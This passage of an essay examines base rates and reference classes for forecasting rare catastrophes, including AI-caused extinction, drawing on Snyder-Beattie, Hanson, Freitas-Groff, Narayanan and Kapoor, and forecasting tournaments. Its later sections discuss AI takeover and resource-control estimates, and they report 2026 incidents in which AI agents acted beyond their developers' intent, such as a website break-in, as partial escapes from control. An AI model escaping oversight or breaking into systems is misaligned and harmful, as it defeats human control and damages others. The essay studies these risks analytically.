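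The rate went out of date because AI models began solving open problems, which Bergal's list of biases did not include. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results on problems where the main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. In October it released papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to a single model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, or roughly 230. At the old rate, mathematicians would have settled about 24 of the 4,000 in a year. The comparison is rough, because the problems on OpenAI's list may not be as hard as those on Wikipedia's. But in November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859 and was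 perhaps the most famous conjecture in mathematics. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it with several programs.

Few people expected this even a year earlier. In the second half of 2025, traders on the prediction market *Will AI solve one of 129 major mathematical conjectures before year X?* put the chance of it happening before 2027 at 13 percent.

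The list of conjectures gave no sign that the rate of solutions would change, since its data fitted a constant rate over centuries. But the rate depended on who was trying to solve the problems as well as on how hard they were, and every solver in the record was human. A forecaster in 2020 could have suspected a change only by thinking about where solutions come from. The rate of a catastrophe can also change if its causes change. This is a reason to trust an old rate less, but a forecaster still wouldn't know whether the new one will be higher or lower.

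### Records that only survivors can read

Human extinction poses an additional problem, because any species that checks its own history will find that it has never died out. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when some outcomes would leave nobody to record them. Survivors will find no past extinction of their own species whether the risk is high or low, so that fact alone has a likelihood ratio of 1. The length of their history can still be evidence about the risk, because survivors could have found a long history or a short one.

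Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of humanity to limit the risk from natural causes such as asteroids, volcanoes and disease. They first set the selection effect aside. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the probability of surviving t years is:

e^(−μt)

Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly risk of extinction had been 1 in 87,000, they would have had about a 10 percent chance of lasting that long. If it had been 1 in 14,000, the chance would have been about one in a million. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues therefore concluded that the true risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. The 3/n bound uses the same reasoning with a 5 percent threshold, and gives 1 in 67,000. If the record begins with the first members of the genus *Homo*, two million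 years ago, the 10 percent threshold gives a limit of 1 in 870,000.

They then tested whether the selection effect could have made these limits too low. In their models, early humans must take some further step, such as developing language or science, before they can study their own past. They first assumed that this step happens by chance at a constant rate. Even if the step would be expected to take billions of years, the limits rise by less than a factor of two, because frequent extinctions would leave only species that took the step unusually early. If a species typically lasted 1,000 years and the step typically took a million, the few species that managed it would do so after about 1,000 years on average, so they would find a much shorter history behind them than humans do.

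The argument fails if the step always takes a fixed time. If it took exactly 200,000 years, every species that reached it would find a 200,000-year record, however dangerous its world had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed time implausible because it requires near certainty that no species could take the step early. They also note that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If human groups differed by more than 100,000 years, the timing was probably not fixed.

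Records that do not depend on human survival provide a further check. Mammal species die out at a rate of at most about 1.8 per million years, and fossils suggest that species of early humans and their close relatives typically lasted between 600,000 and a million years. There have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years. These figures are consistent with the limits. The one exception is the frequency of very large volcanic eruptions, which may occur every 17,000 years, but these need not threaten extinction. People in southern Africa survived the most severe eruption of the past two million years, and most great apes show no sign of a population collapse at the time.

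These limits apply only to dangers that have stayed constant or declined. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 of the 200,000 years. If they had carried a 1 percent risk of extinction in each of those years, humanity would still have had a 44 percent chance of surviving to the present, and the earlier millennia add no information about them. Modern conditions can also make a natural danger worse, as when air travel spreads a disease. The limits can then be used to calculate how much worse the danger must have become for a claim to be true. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year must explain how modern life made it at least 14 times more dangerous.

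The doomsday argument gives a much higher figure than the natural limits because it counts births instead of years. It assumes that people alive today are typical of all the humans who will ever live, and so are unlikely to be among the first 1 percent. Simpson derives from this a risk of about 0.2 percent a year, 174 times the 1 in 87,000 limit. Many more people are born in a modern year than in a prehistoric one, so a modern year counts for many more trials. Counting this way makes sense if the danger grows with the number of births, which the danger from asteroids does not.

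Simpson also warns against starting the count of births at a recent landmark. The small number of people born since the invention of nuclear weapons is no reason to expect humanity to end soon, because people at any time in history could have picked a recent event and counted from there.

### Near misses and nuclear war

Nuclear war is a less extreme case, since many possible nuclear wars would leave survivors to record them. At least two states have had nuclear weapons since 1949, and no two have fought a nuclear war with each other. For the 76 full years from 1950 to 2025, Laplace's rule gives a 1.3 percent chance of such a war in the next year, the Jeffreys version gives 0.65 percent, and the upper bound is 3.9 percent. These estimates also depend on the starting date. Someone who starts in 1992 because they think the end of the Cold War made the world safer gets 2.8 percent from Laplace's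 rule. The estimate is higher because the period is shorter.

A forecaster can try to improve the estimate by using a proxy class of events that are more common than the catastrophe and might lead to it. For nuclear war, these are near misses. The forecaster estimates how often they happen and multiplies that rate by the chance that one turns into a war. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote President Kennedy's view that the odds of nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis were "somewhere between one out of three and even". If such a crisis happens once every 76 years, those odds imply an average risk of war of 0.4 to 0.7 percent a year.

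That estimate is more uncertain than it looks. A single crisis in 76 years is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from one every 14 years to one every 3,000 years. The odds that the crisis would lead to war came from one participant's judgement. Kennedy thought peace at least as likely as war, so the peaceful ending is only weak evidence about whether those odds were right.

Collecting more near misses does not necessarily improve the estimate. Suppose that historians identify 5 years with a serious crisis among the 76, and that none of the crises led to war. Laplace's rule gives a 7.7 percent chance of a crisis next year (6/78) and a 14 percent chance that it leads to war (1/7), for a combined risk of 1.1 percent. If a wider search finds 20 such years, the chance of a crisis rises to 27 percent, but the chance that it leads to war falls to 4.5 percent. The combined risk is then 1.2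 percent, almost the same as before and close to the 1.3 percent that the rule gives without any near misses.

Near misses are more useful when the details show how close each one came. If an accidental missile launch requires three separate failures and several incidents involved two, investigators can estimate how often the third would occur from tests or from cases where it happened elsewhere. This requires reasoning about causes as well as counting cases.

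The chance that a nuclear war would cause extinction is even harder to estimate, because there are no nuclear wars to observe. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues suppose for illustration that 1 in 1,000 would kill everyone. With the lower of Kennedy's odds, the risk of extinction in 1962 would then have been about 1 in 3,000, more than four times their firmest limit on all natural risks combined. They use this to argue that human-caused risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledge that such comparisons are far more speculative. If only 1 in 100,000 nuclear wars would kill everyone, the risk in 1962 would have been below their limit on natural risks.

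### Why past losses understate rare disasters

Governments and insurers often judge a danger by its average past losses. This works for car accidents, which are common and limited in size, but not for harms that come mostly from a few enormous events. Suppose nuclear war has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would kill a billion people. The expected loss is 10 million deaths a year, but there is a 47 percent chance that 76 years will pass without any deaths.

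The problem remains even when there are many past disasters to study. Distributions in which very large events are rare, but not rare enough to ignore, have heavy tails. A standard example is the Pareto distribution. Suppose that every disaster of some kind kills at least 1,000 people, and that the chance of one killing more than x people is:

(1,000 / x)^α

A smaller α means a heavier tail. If α is greater than 1, the average number of deaths is 1,000 × α/(α − 1). If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless something limits the size of a disaster.

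If α is 1.1, the average is 11,000 deaths, but half of disasters kill fewer than 1,900 people. Only one disaster in a hundred kills more than about 66,000, but those disasters account for two-thirds of the average. A record of 100 disasters has a 37 percent chance of containing none that large, in which case its average would be about 3,800. People who relied on that record would underestimate the average by nearly two-thirds, and most new disasters would seem to confirm their estimate until a very large one occurred.

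A forecaster might instead fit a curve to the smaller disasters and extend it to one that would kill everyone. The result depends heavily on the curve's exponent, α. If α is 1.1, about one disaster in 39 million would kill 8 billion people. If α is 0.9, about one in 1.6 million would. A record of 100 disasters is usually too small to distinguish between these two values, although the worst outcome is 24 times as likely under the lower one.

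Extending the curve also assumes that whatever limits or spreads damage in small disasters works the same way in the largest ones. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it killed virtually everyone across a wide range of environments and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Remote communities might therefore survive disasters that the curve counts as killing everyone, which would make extinction less likely than the curve implies. A weapon or technology that could reach those communities would make extinction more likely. Records of earthquakes, epidemics or conventional wars cannot show how likely anyone is to build one.

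## What the arrival of superhuman AI is compared with

No AI system yet outperforms people at everything, so a forecaster who wants a base rate for what happens when one does has to borrow it from other events. Between 2008 and 2010, three people who argued about the question online chose different events and reached predictions that cannot all be right:

| Who | Past cases | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
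| Robin Hanson, an economist | Sudden increases in the rate of economic growth | Growth becomes far faster, and no single project takes over |
| taw, a pseudonymous blogger | Beliefs that a new world was coming | Almost certainly nothing of the kind happens |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long warned about AI | The origins of life and of human design | A change so large that forecasts of continuity will look absurdly cautious |

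### Jumps in growth

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world economic output over the past two million years. Output seemed to grow at a steady rate for long periods and then switch to a much faster one. It doubled about every 230,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 860 years after farming spread, and every 15 years in the industrial era. For the time before humans, Hanson used the size of the largest animal brains, which doubled about every 34 million years. Each new rate is about 60 to 270 times as fast as the one before.

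Hanson then assumed that the next jump would be as large as one of the earlier ones. His preferred curve gave a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on which earlier jump he used. But another curve in the same paper fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent instead of 1.7, and puts the next doubling time anywhere from two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson also had only two population estimates for the whole period before 10,000 BC. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a later discussion of this kind of evidence, took it for granted that the long-run figures are noisy.

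The predicted doubling time also changed as people repeated it. Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) gave a week to a month, while Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) attributed one to two weeks to him. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson explained the week to a month as a 15-year doubling time divided by 60 to 250, but that division gives three weeks to three months. The shorter range requires the 6.3-year doubling time that his preferred curve assigns to industry once it reaches full speed. In *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* (2022), he expected the jump within about 150 years and was no longer sure that AI would cause it.

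The danger from AI depends more on who would gain from such a jump. Some people feared that one AI in a basement might improve itself within weeks until it could take over the world. Hanson answered that early adopters seem to have gained less with each successive jump, and he suggested three reasons. The economy now doubles in fewer generations, so a head start lasts for fewer of them. People can now copy a new idea, whereas those who had one used to displace those who didn't. Economies have also come to depend on one another, so Britain did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe even though it began the Industrial Revolution. Hanson concluded that the next jump would bring moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

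That trend is based on at most four jumps, and it may not continue if AI is harder to copy than earlier inventions. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, whereas the owner of an AI can keep its code on a private server.

### A class with no successes

taw was criticising belief in the singularity, a sudden break with past trends that self-improving machines would bring about. taw put it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and said that the class was huge and had a success rate of zero.

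Commenters answered with examples of new worlds that did come, such as farming, the Industrial Revolution and the internet. These show that life sometimes changes fundamentally, but taw's reference class consists of predictions, so an event raises its success rate only if somebody predicted it. Nobody is known to have foreseen farming. As one commenter remarked, it's easy to believe in penicillin after its invention. Heavier-than-air flight is a better counterexample, because people had predicted it and tried unsuccessfully to achieve it for generations before the Wright brothers.

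A defender of taw could reply that aeroplanes brought only faster travel, not a new world. But one could say something similar of almost any prediction that came true, since successful technologies soon seem ordinary. The success rate may be zero partly because people stop counting a belief as part of the class once it comes true.

Yudkowsky replied with his own reference class, "beliefs the future will be just like the past", and gave it a success rate of zero too. This reply was weaker than it seemed, because taw did not have to believe that everything would stay the same. A person can be sure that something will transform the world in the next century and still doubt each particular candidate.

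Even if the success rate of zero is accurate, it doesn't make the probability negligible. taw never counted the beliefs. If there were 100 and all failed, Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1 percent chance, with a 95 percent upper bound of about 3 percent. With 1,000 failures, the figures are 0.1 and 0.3 percent. To use 1,000 cases, a forecaster would have to treat a claim about computers as exchangeable with the prophecies of many religious sects.

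taw also mentioned a narrower class, predictions that depend on technology which is nowhere near existing, and thought their success rate was tiny. This was a fair description of superhuman AI at the time. It doesn't fit a field whose systems have since helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, so the case has moved out of the class. taw did recognise that the choice was open to dispute, and wrote in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (2009) that finding the proper class is not straightforward.

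### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky proposed his main reference class mainly to show how easy it is to find one that suits a conclusion, and he declined to rely on it. The class consisted of great changes in how complex things come to be designed. Its two members were the beginning of life and the point at which humans began to design things that evolution had not. A prediction that the world would carry on much as before would have been badly wrong both times.

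Yudkowsky called the exchange "reference class tennis", a game in which nobody can win a point. If a single AI suddenly races ahead of everyone, people will say it was like the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it was like the invention of farming. If nothing happens, they will say the excitement was like the prophecies in the Book of Daniel. Whichever comparison fits will seem obvious once the result is known, but nobody can tell beforehand which one to use. He also suspected that people choose a class to fit a view they already hold for other reasons. Calling the result an "outside view" hides those reasons from criticism.

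Yudkowsky accepted the use of base rates when the new case resembles the old ones as closely as they resemble one another. If a student planned to finish each of the last three assignments about ten days early but finished each a day or two before the deadline, the next one will probably also be finished just before the deadline, whatever the student now says. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He did not think farming and a self-improving AI were similar enough to reason about in this way.

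Hanson replied in the comments that the inside and outside views differ only by degree, and that a forecast is as good as the concepts behind it. He preferred concepts close to the surface, such as growth rates, that people already know are useful, and he asked how well "intelligence" and "self-improving" had worked for prediction. Yudkowsky wanted to strip the labels from the past events and ask how much the bare facts reveal about AI. Both proposals can be applied before the outcome is known, so the choice of reference class isn't entirely arbitrary. But none of the three classes meets these standards well. Hanson's jumps include the growth of animal brains, which has little in common with the growth of an economy, the beliefs in taw's class range from religion to engineering, and Yudkowsky's class has only two cases.

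### A survey of many classes

Freitas-Groff gave a more practical answer to the complaint in 2023. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of their base rates suggests a reasonable range, and listing them reveals which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. The survey estimates the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction within about 50 years:

| Class | Range | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
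|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 0–67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Past inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61–6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Product defects | Near 0–58.5% | 2.29% | 0.0645% |
| AI systems to date | 0–0.104% | 0.0718% | 0.139% |
| Known extinction threats | 0–0.056% | 0.00539% | 0.000365% |

Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and a few numbers in it conflict. For AI systems to date, the geometric mean is above the top of the range, which is impossible. The 0.104 percent appears to be a ten-year figure, and the same yearly rate over 50 years gives about 0.5 percent. For newly dominant species, another part of the survey gives means of 8.24 and 0.907 percent.

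The highest estimates come from what humans did to other animals. About half of all large animal species died out after humans arrived, as did two-thirds of the genera, which are groups of related species. Freitas-Groff then adjusted for humans being unusual. The other seven species of great ape are not known to have exterminated anything, so the average across all eight is one-eighth of 50 percent, or about 6 percent. Averaging over 450 primate species instead gives 0.1 percent. The survey also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. Each predator raised a given bird species' chance of dying out by roughly 0.6 percentage points, while each plant-eater left it unchanged.

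Humans took thousands of years to do this damage, so the survey had to convert it into a 50-year risk. If AI changes the world no faster than a biological species does, the estimates based on humans fall to about zero. If the speed of change instead depends on the amount of computation, an AI might do the equivalent of all human thinking to date within 50 years, and the estimates stay as they are. Freitas-Groff gave weight to both possibilities.

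People who worry about AI already use this comparison. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, points out that the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. Most of their arguments concern intelligence in general, so if they are sound they should also apply to intelligent animals. Freitas-Groff mentions a difficulty that Joe Carlsmith raised: chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice, but the fate of mice never depended on chimpanzees. An AI also might not hunt or carry diseases, as new species can, and people design AI, whereas mammoths had no influence on what humans were like.

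The sample is also smaller than it looks. Many species of large animals died out, but humans caused much of this, so the extinctions are closer to a single case than to hundreds. Hanson counted the arrival of humans as one of his jumps in growth, and drew a reassuring conclusion from the series.

The lowest estimates come from other dangers for which someone has calculated a chance of extinction, such as asteroids, exploding stars, pandemics and nuclear war. The highest of these estimates, 0.056 percent over 50 years, comes from extending a curve of past bioterrorist attacks to an attack that kills 8 billion people. One reason to use this class is that people argue AI could also end humanity, and killing everyone is difficult by any method. But an AI could pursue the survivors, which an asteroid cannot do, so Freitas-Groff expects the class to give too low a figure. On the other hand, researchers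 have studied most of these threats closely, and one might give AI a lower probability because its danger is harder to demonstrate.

The estimate for known threats also includes the chance that the event happens. Large asteroids rarely strike, while forecasters usually assume that superhuman AI will arrive. If we count only the risk when the event occurs, the average rises to 0.12 percent, more than 20 times the figure in the table.

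Freitas-Groff thinks the most obvious reference class for AI is past inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction. None of them caused it, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the Jeffreys prior and the number of inventions in the class. Because the calculation leaves out everything else known about human survival, Freitas-Groff suggests treating the estimate as an upper bound.

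After newly dominant species, product defects have the widest range of probabilities, because it is unclear which defects count. In the United States, 58.5 percent of car models undergo a recall within 50 years of production, but the chance that a defect in a given car part kills the owner is about 3 in a billion. Recalls also become more common as a society grows more careful, so the recall rate can rise while cars get safer. Freitas-Groff finds product defects and AI systems to date among the least informative classes.

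### How the averaging rule changes the result

The arithmetic mean of a set of estimates is their sum divided by their number. The geometric mean of n estimates is the nth root of their product. Freitas-Groff took the geometric mean of the odds rather than the probabilities, which makes little difference when the probabilities are small. For estimates of 10 percent and 0.001 percent, the arithmetic mean is about 5 percent and the geometric mean is about 0.1 percent.

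An arithmetic mean depends mostly on the largest estimates, while very small estimates can greatly lower a geometric mean. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next lowest estimate. One of the known threats, a collapse of the vacuum of space, has a yearly probability of at most 10^(−660). Leaving it in would lower a simple geometric mean of the 16 threats in the list by about 40 powers of ten.

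Weighting all five classes by how informative Freitas-Groff considers each one gives an arithmetic mean of 3.75 percent and a geometric mean of 0.032 percent. The choice of averaging rule alone changes the result by a factor of more than 100.

There is a good argument for the arithmetic mean if exactly one of the classes is the right guide and each class's weight is the probability that it is the right one. For example, an even chance of facing a 10 percent risk or a 0.001 percent risk amounts to an overall risk of about 5 percent. Forecasters often use geometric means to combine the opinions of several people. The survey doesn't quite fit either case, since several of its entries describe the same extinctions in different ways and its weights are partly intuitive.

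Freitas-Groff combined and interpreted the classes in various ways and arrived at probabilities of extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Extinction is unlikely across this whole range, but even 1 in 10,000 is high enough that the case for considering the risk doesn't depend only on the size of the stakes. Someone would need reasons beyond these base rates to conclude that AI will probably kill everyone or that the risk is one in a billion.

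### Control of resources

Freitas-Groff also estimated how much of the resources now available to people an AI would come to control. These figures are much higher, from 5 to 60 percent, with means of about 16 and 26 percent depending on the averaging rule. They draw on four classes:

- Newly dominant species average 6 percent over 50 years. One of the measures is that humans use half of the world's land.
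- Inventions that might have transformed society did so about 14 percent of the time.
- Governments and companies average 20 percent. They pool the thinking of many people, which arguably makes them more intelligent than any individual.
- Extending past trends in the automation of work gives AI between 34 and 69 percent of the economy.

These numbers measure different things. The figure for inventions is a probability that society changes, while the others are shares of land, money or work. Government spending is also a poor model of a takeover, because taxpayers can vote and often get something in return. Likewise, an AI that does half the work doesn't necessarily control anything if people can still switch it off or redirect it.

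Freitas-Groff accepts that an AI's control of resources could benefit people. The survey places the risk of a permanent disaster, which includes humanity losing control of its future without dying out, between the figures for extinction and those for AI control of resources. That range is wide, and the reference classes provide little information about where in it the risk falls.

### Whether any class is good enough

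In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) conclude that nobody should base policy on these probabilities. They grant that no reference class is perfect, and rank forecasts by how closely the process behind past cases resembles the one behind the new case. Coin tosses are the easiest to forecast. An insurer's estimate for car accidents might vary by 20 percent depending on which past data it uses, which is good enough for business. A country's departure from the eurozone is harder to forecast, but one can still compare it with other broken agreements or forced changes of currency. Human extinction from AI is so unlike anything before it that Narayanan and Kapoor think past cases cannot supply a probability.

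They consider animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents as possible classes and reject all three. The main uncertainties are whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it, and they argue that none of these events bears on either. This is too strong as a general claim, because what humans did to other species is some evidence of what can happen to the less capable side. But Freitas-Groff's results support their doubts about the numbers, since an estimate that defensible choices can move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 reflects those choices more than the evidence.

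Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They argue that a government which restricts people's freedom must give reasons that the people affected could accept. In their view, stopping companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download would impose a real burden that a guess about extinction could not justify. They don't mind if researchers or companies make such forecasts for their own use. They want governments to adopt policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and to reject limits on AI development because they believe such limits would probably increase the danger.

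A reader replied below the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that limits on development are unnecessary. The reader added that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk were high. The reply is correct about the probabilities, because without a suitable reference class, estimates of 10 percent and one in a million both lose their support.

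Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of evidence falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle about who must justify a policy, but it does not make extinction less likely. It is also harder to apply when an activity the government leaves alone might kill people who never agreed to the risk.

Avoiding a reference class altogether is difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor have since argued that people should treat AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects spread over decades. This is also a forecast from past cases, though without a number. Those technologies may well be a better comparison than the extinction of the mammoths, but the choice needs the same defence as any other class, including an explanation of why a technology that can make plans and act on them should develop like ones that cannot.

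### What accidents with AI add to the record

Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency falls as energy rises, so they can estimate how often much larger impacts occur. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would fill the sky with dust and ruin farming worldwide. If AI accidents followed a similar pattern, one could estimate the chance of a catastrophe by counting small accidents.

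Freitas-Groff tried this with a public database of AI incidents going back to 1982. At most a few dozen of the incidents had killed anyone, or fewer than ten by a stricter count. Freitas-Groff fitted 12 curves to the numbers of people harmed and extended each one to 8 billion deaths. Nine gave a yearly probability of zero. The other three, which had heavier tails, gave between 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 9,600, and the highest of these came from counting victims of repression along with the dead. None of the curves passed a test of fit to the data.

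The results also depend on what counts as one trial. One in nine major AI companies had a critical incident on record, compared with about 1 in 2,900 of all AI companies. The database defines a critical incident as one that killed or nearly killed many people, or that seriously disrupted a country or the world.

In several of the 2026 incidents, AI agents did things their developers had not intended, as in the break-in at Hugging Face. The incidents add little or nothing to the count of deaths, so they would hardly change Freitas-Groff's curves. But most stories of an AI catastrophe include an escape from human control, and these incidents show that partial escapes happen in practice. Anyone who gave extinction a low probability because they thought such escapes were nearly impossible should now raise that estimate, but people who already expected them have less reason to change their minds.

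Many more incidents of this kind would not settle how likely a very large one is. If 1,000 happened in a year and none became a catastrophe, Laplace's rule would give the next incident about a 0.1 percent chance of becoming one. But if another 1,000 happened the following year, the rule would put the chance of at least one catastrophe among them at 1,000/2,001, or about 50 percent. That figure is not credible, because it comes mostly from the rule's assumptions, but the calculation shows that a long record of harmless incidents gives little reassurance about an equally long series of future ones.

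Small accidents can also differ from large ones in kind. Many stay small because people notice them and intervene, while extinction would require people to fail completely to stop the accident. When an agent breaks into a website and then loses its access, the incident doesn't show what would happen if nobody could take the access away. To learn about the largest accidents from the small ones, investigators would need to know what stopped each agent and whether the same safeguard would stop a more capable one.

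## What experiments and tournaments show about base rates

Researchers have mostly tested the outside view on ordinary questions, such as when a student will finish an assignment or whether a government will fall. The answers are soon known, so researchers can check whether base rates make forecasts more accurate. They usually do, though how much they help varies a good deal.

### Plans, conflicts and investments

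Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything went as badly as possible, they predicted an average of only 49 days.

In another of their experiments, students predicted when they would complete a computer assignment. Some first recalled how they had finished similar assignments, but this made little difference. Others were also asked to explain how the new assignment might turn out like the old ones. About 60 percent of this group finished by the time they had predicted, compared with about 30 percent of students who recalled nothing. Like Fox in Kahneman's story, the students needed prompting to apply a record they already knew.

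Flyvbjerg's data show that professionals make the same mistake. In 258 transport projects across 20 countries, costs exceeded estimates by an average of 45 percent for rail, 34 percent for bridges and tunnels and 20 percent for roads. New rail lines attracted about half the passengers that planners forecast. The estimates were biased, which is a good reason to correct them, but testing the correction fairly requires projects that were not used to calculate it. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016) compared reference class forecasting with standard project-management methods on real projects and found it the most accurate for both cost and time.

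Conflicts are harder to put into classes. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) gave experts descriptions of eight conflicts and asked which of several decisions the parties would make. Experts who used only their judgement were right 32 percent of the time, little better than guessing. Others listed similar past conflicts, rated how similar each one was and noted how it had ended. The forecasts that the researchers derived from these answers were right 46 percent of the time. The figure rose to 60 percent for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one, but these experts may already have known more about the conflict.

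In *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) asked private-equity investors to forecast the return on a current deal and then list comparable past deals. The forecasts were almost 50 percent higher than the average return on the deals the investors listed. In a second study, on film revenues, weighting several past films by their similarity to the new one worked better than relying on a single analogy. One vivid case can easily mislead, and the first case that comes to mind is often a famous success.

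### Tournaments on world politics

The largest body of evidence comes from the forecasting tournament of 2011 to 2015 that Schoemaker and Tetlock described. Its organisers randomly assigned some forecasters to a training session that took less than an hour. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, report that trained forecasters were 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones in each of the four years. Accuracy here means the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

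(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80 percent to something that happens scores 0.04, and one who gives it 20 percent scores 0.64.

The training covered several techniques, so we cannot credit all of the improvement to base rates. To separate the techniques, Chang and colleagues examined forecasters' written explanations. Of the principles in the training, using comparison classes was most strongly associated with accuracy. This suggests that comparison classes help, but forecasters probably mention one most often when an obvious one exists, and those questions may be easier anyway.

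Almost all of these questions resolved within months or a couple of years, and most had plenty of precedents. Later large collections of forecasts cover a similar range. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts, with forecasts made hours to years ahead. The forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but those on some of the most consequential subjects were systematically biased.

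### Forecasts over decades

Few people have recorded long-range forecasts in a form that anyone can score. Open Philanthropy reviewed the historical record and found that many old forecasts were too imprecise to judge. Others were precise but depended on secret or untrustworthy information, or on a statistic that governments no longer collect reliably.

In 1988, Tetlock started asking specialists and generalists for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored the forecasts from 1988 and 1997 on changes in national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons. They chose subjects where change is rare to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being accurate. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders.

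*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* reports its results as AUC, the probability that a forecaster assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. For nuclear weapons over 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. Borders were harder to predict, with a score of 0.86 even over five years, but no score fell below 0.75.

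These impressive results count against the view that nobody can foresee anything 25 years ahead. But AUC measures only whether forecasters put cases in the right order, so dividing every probability by ten would leave the score unchanged. The dispute about AI and extinction is over whether the probability is nearer 0.4 percent or 3 percent, and a good ranking of countries can't show which of two such levels is right. The forecasters could also learn a lot from each country's record, since a state with a nuclear programme and hostile neighbours is an obvious candidate to build a bomb.

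### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In March 2022, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments were poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback is slow and good early indicators of distant outcomes are hard to find. That June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped found, began a tournament designed to deal with these problems. *The Extinction Tournament* describes the hope that experts would supply knowledge and superforecasters skill at prediction, and that the two groups would converge on good estimates.

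The tournament ran until October 2022 and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biology and other risks. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) describes its four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and finally each team studied other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them, which produced more than five million words.

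Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to award prizes, they used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those who came closest scored highest. The organisers also gave prizes for good explanations.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and catastrophe meant more than 10 percent of people dying within five years.

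| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |

The experts and superforecasters agreed on natural causes such as asteroids, which have a long record. Their estimate works out to roughly 1 in 1.8 million a year, about a twentieth of the 1 in 87,000 upper limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the age of humanity. Karger, the institute's research director, took the agreement as evidence that experts do not simply exaggerate every danger. For AI and nuclear war, where the record is much less useful, the experts' extinction estimates were seven or eight times as high as the superforecasters'.

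Hadshar, who summarised the teams' explanations with the institute, found that sceptics stressed how hard it would be to kill everyone. Some cited base rates, and others pointed to the millions of people who live in deserts, jungles and other remote places that an AI would have little reason to search. Sceptics also argued that experts and enthusiasts had a long record of predicting advanced AI too soon. People who gave higher estimates replied that AI had recently advanced faster than expected, and that it might invent weapons nobody had thought of.

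### How much the numbers can bear

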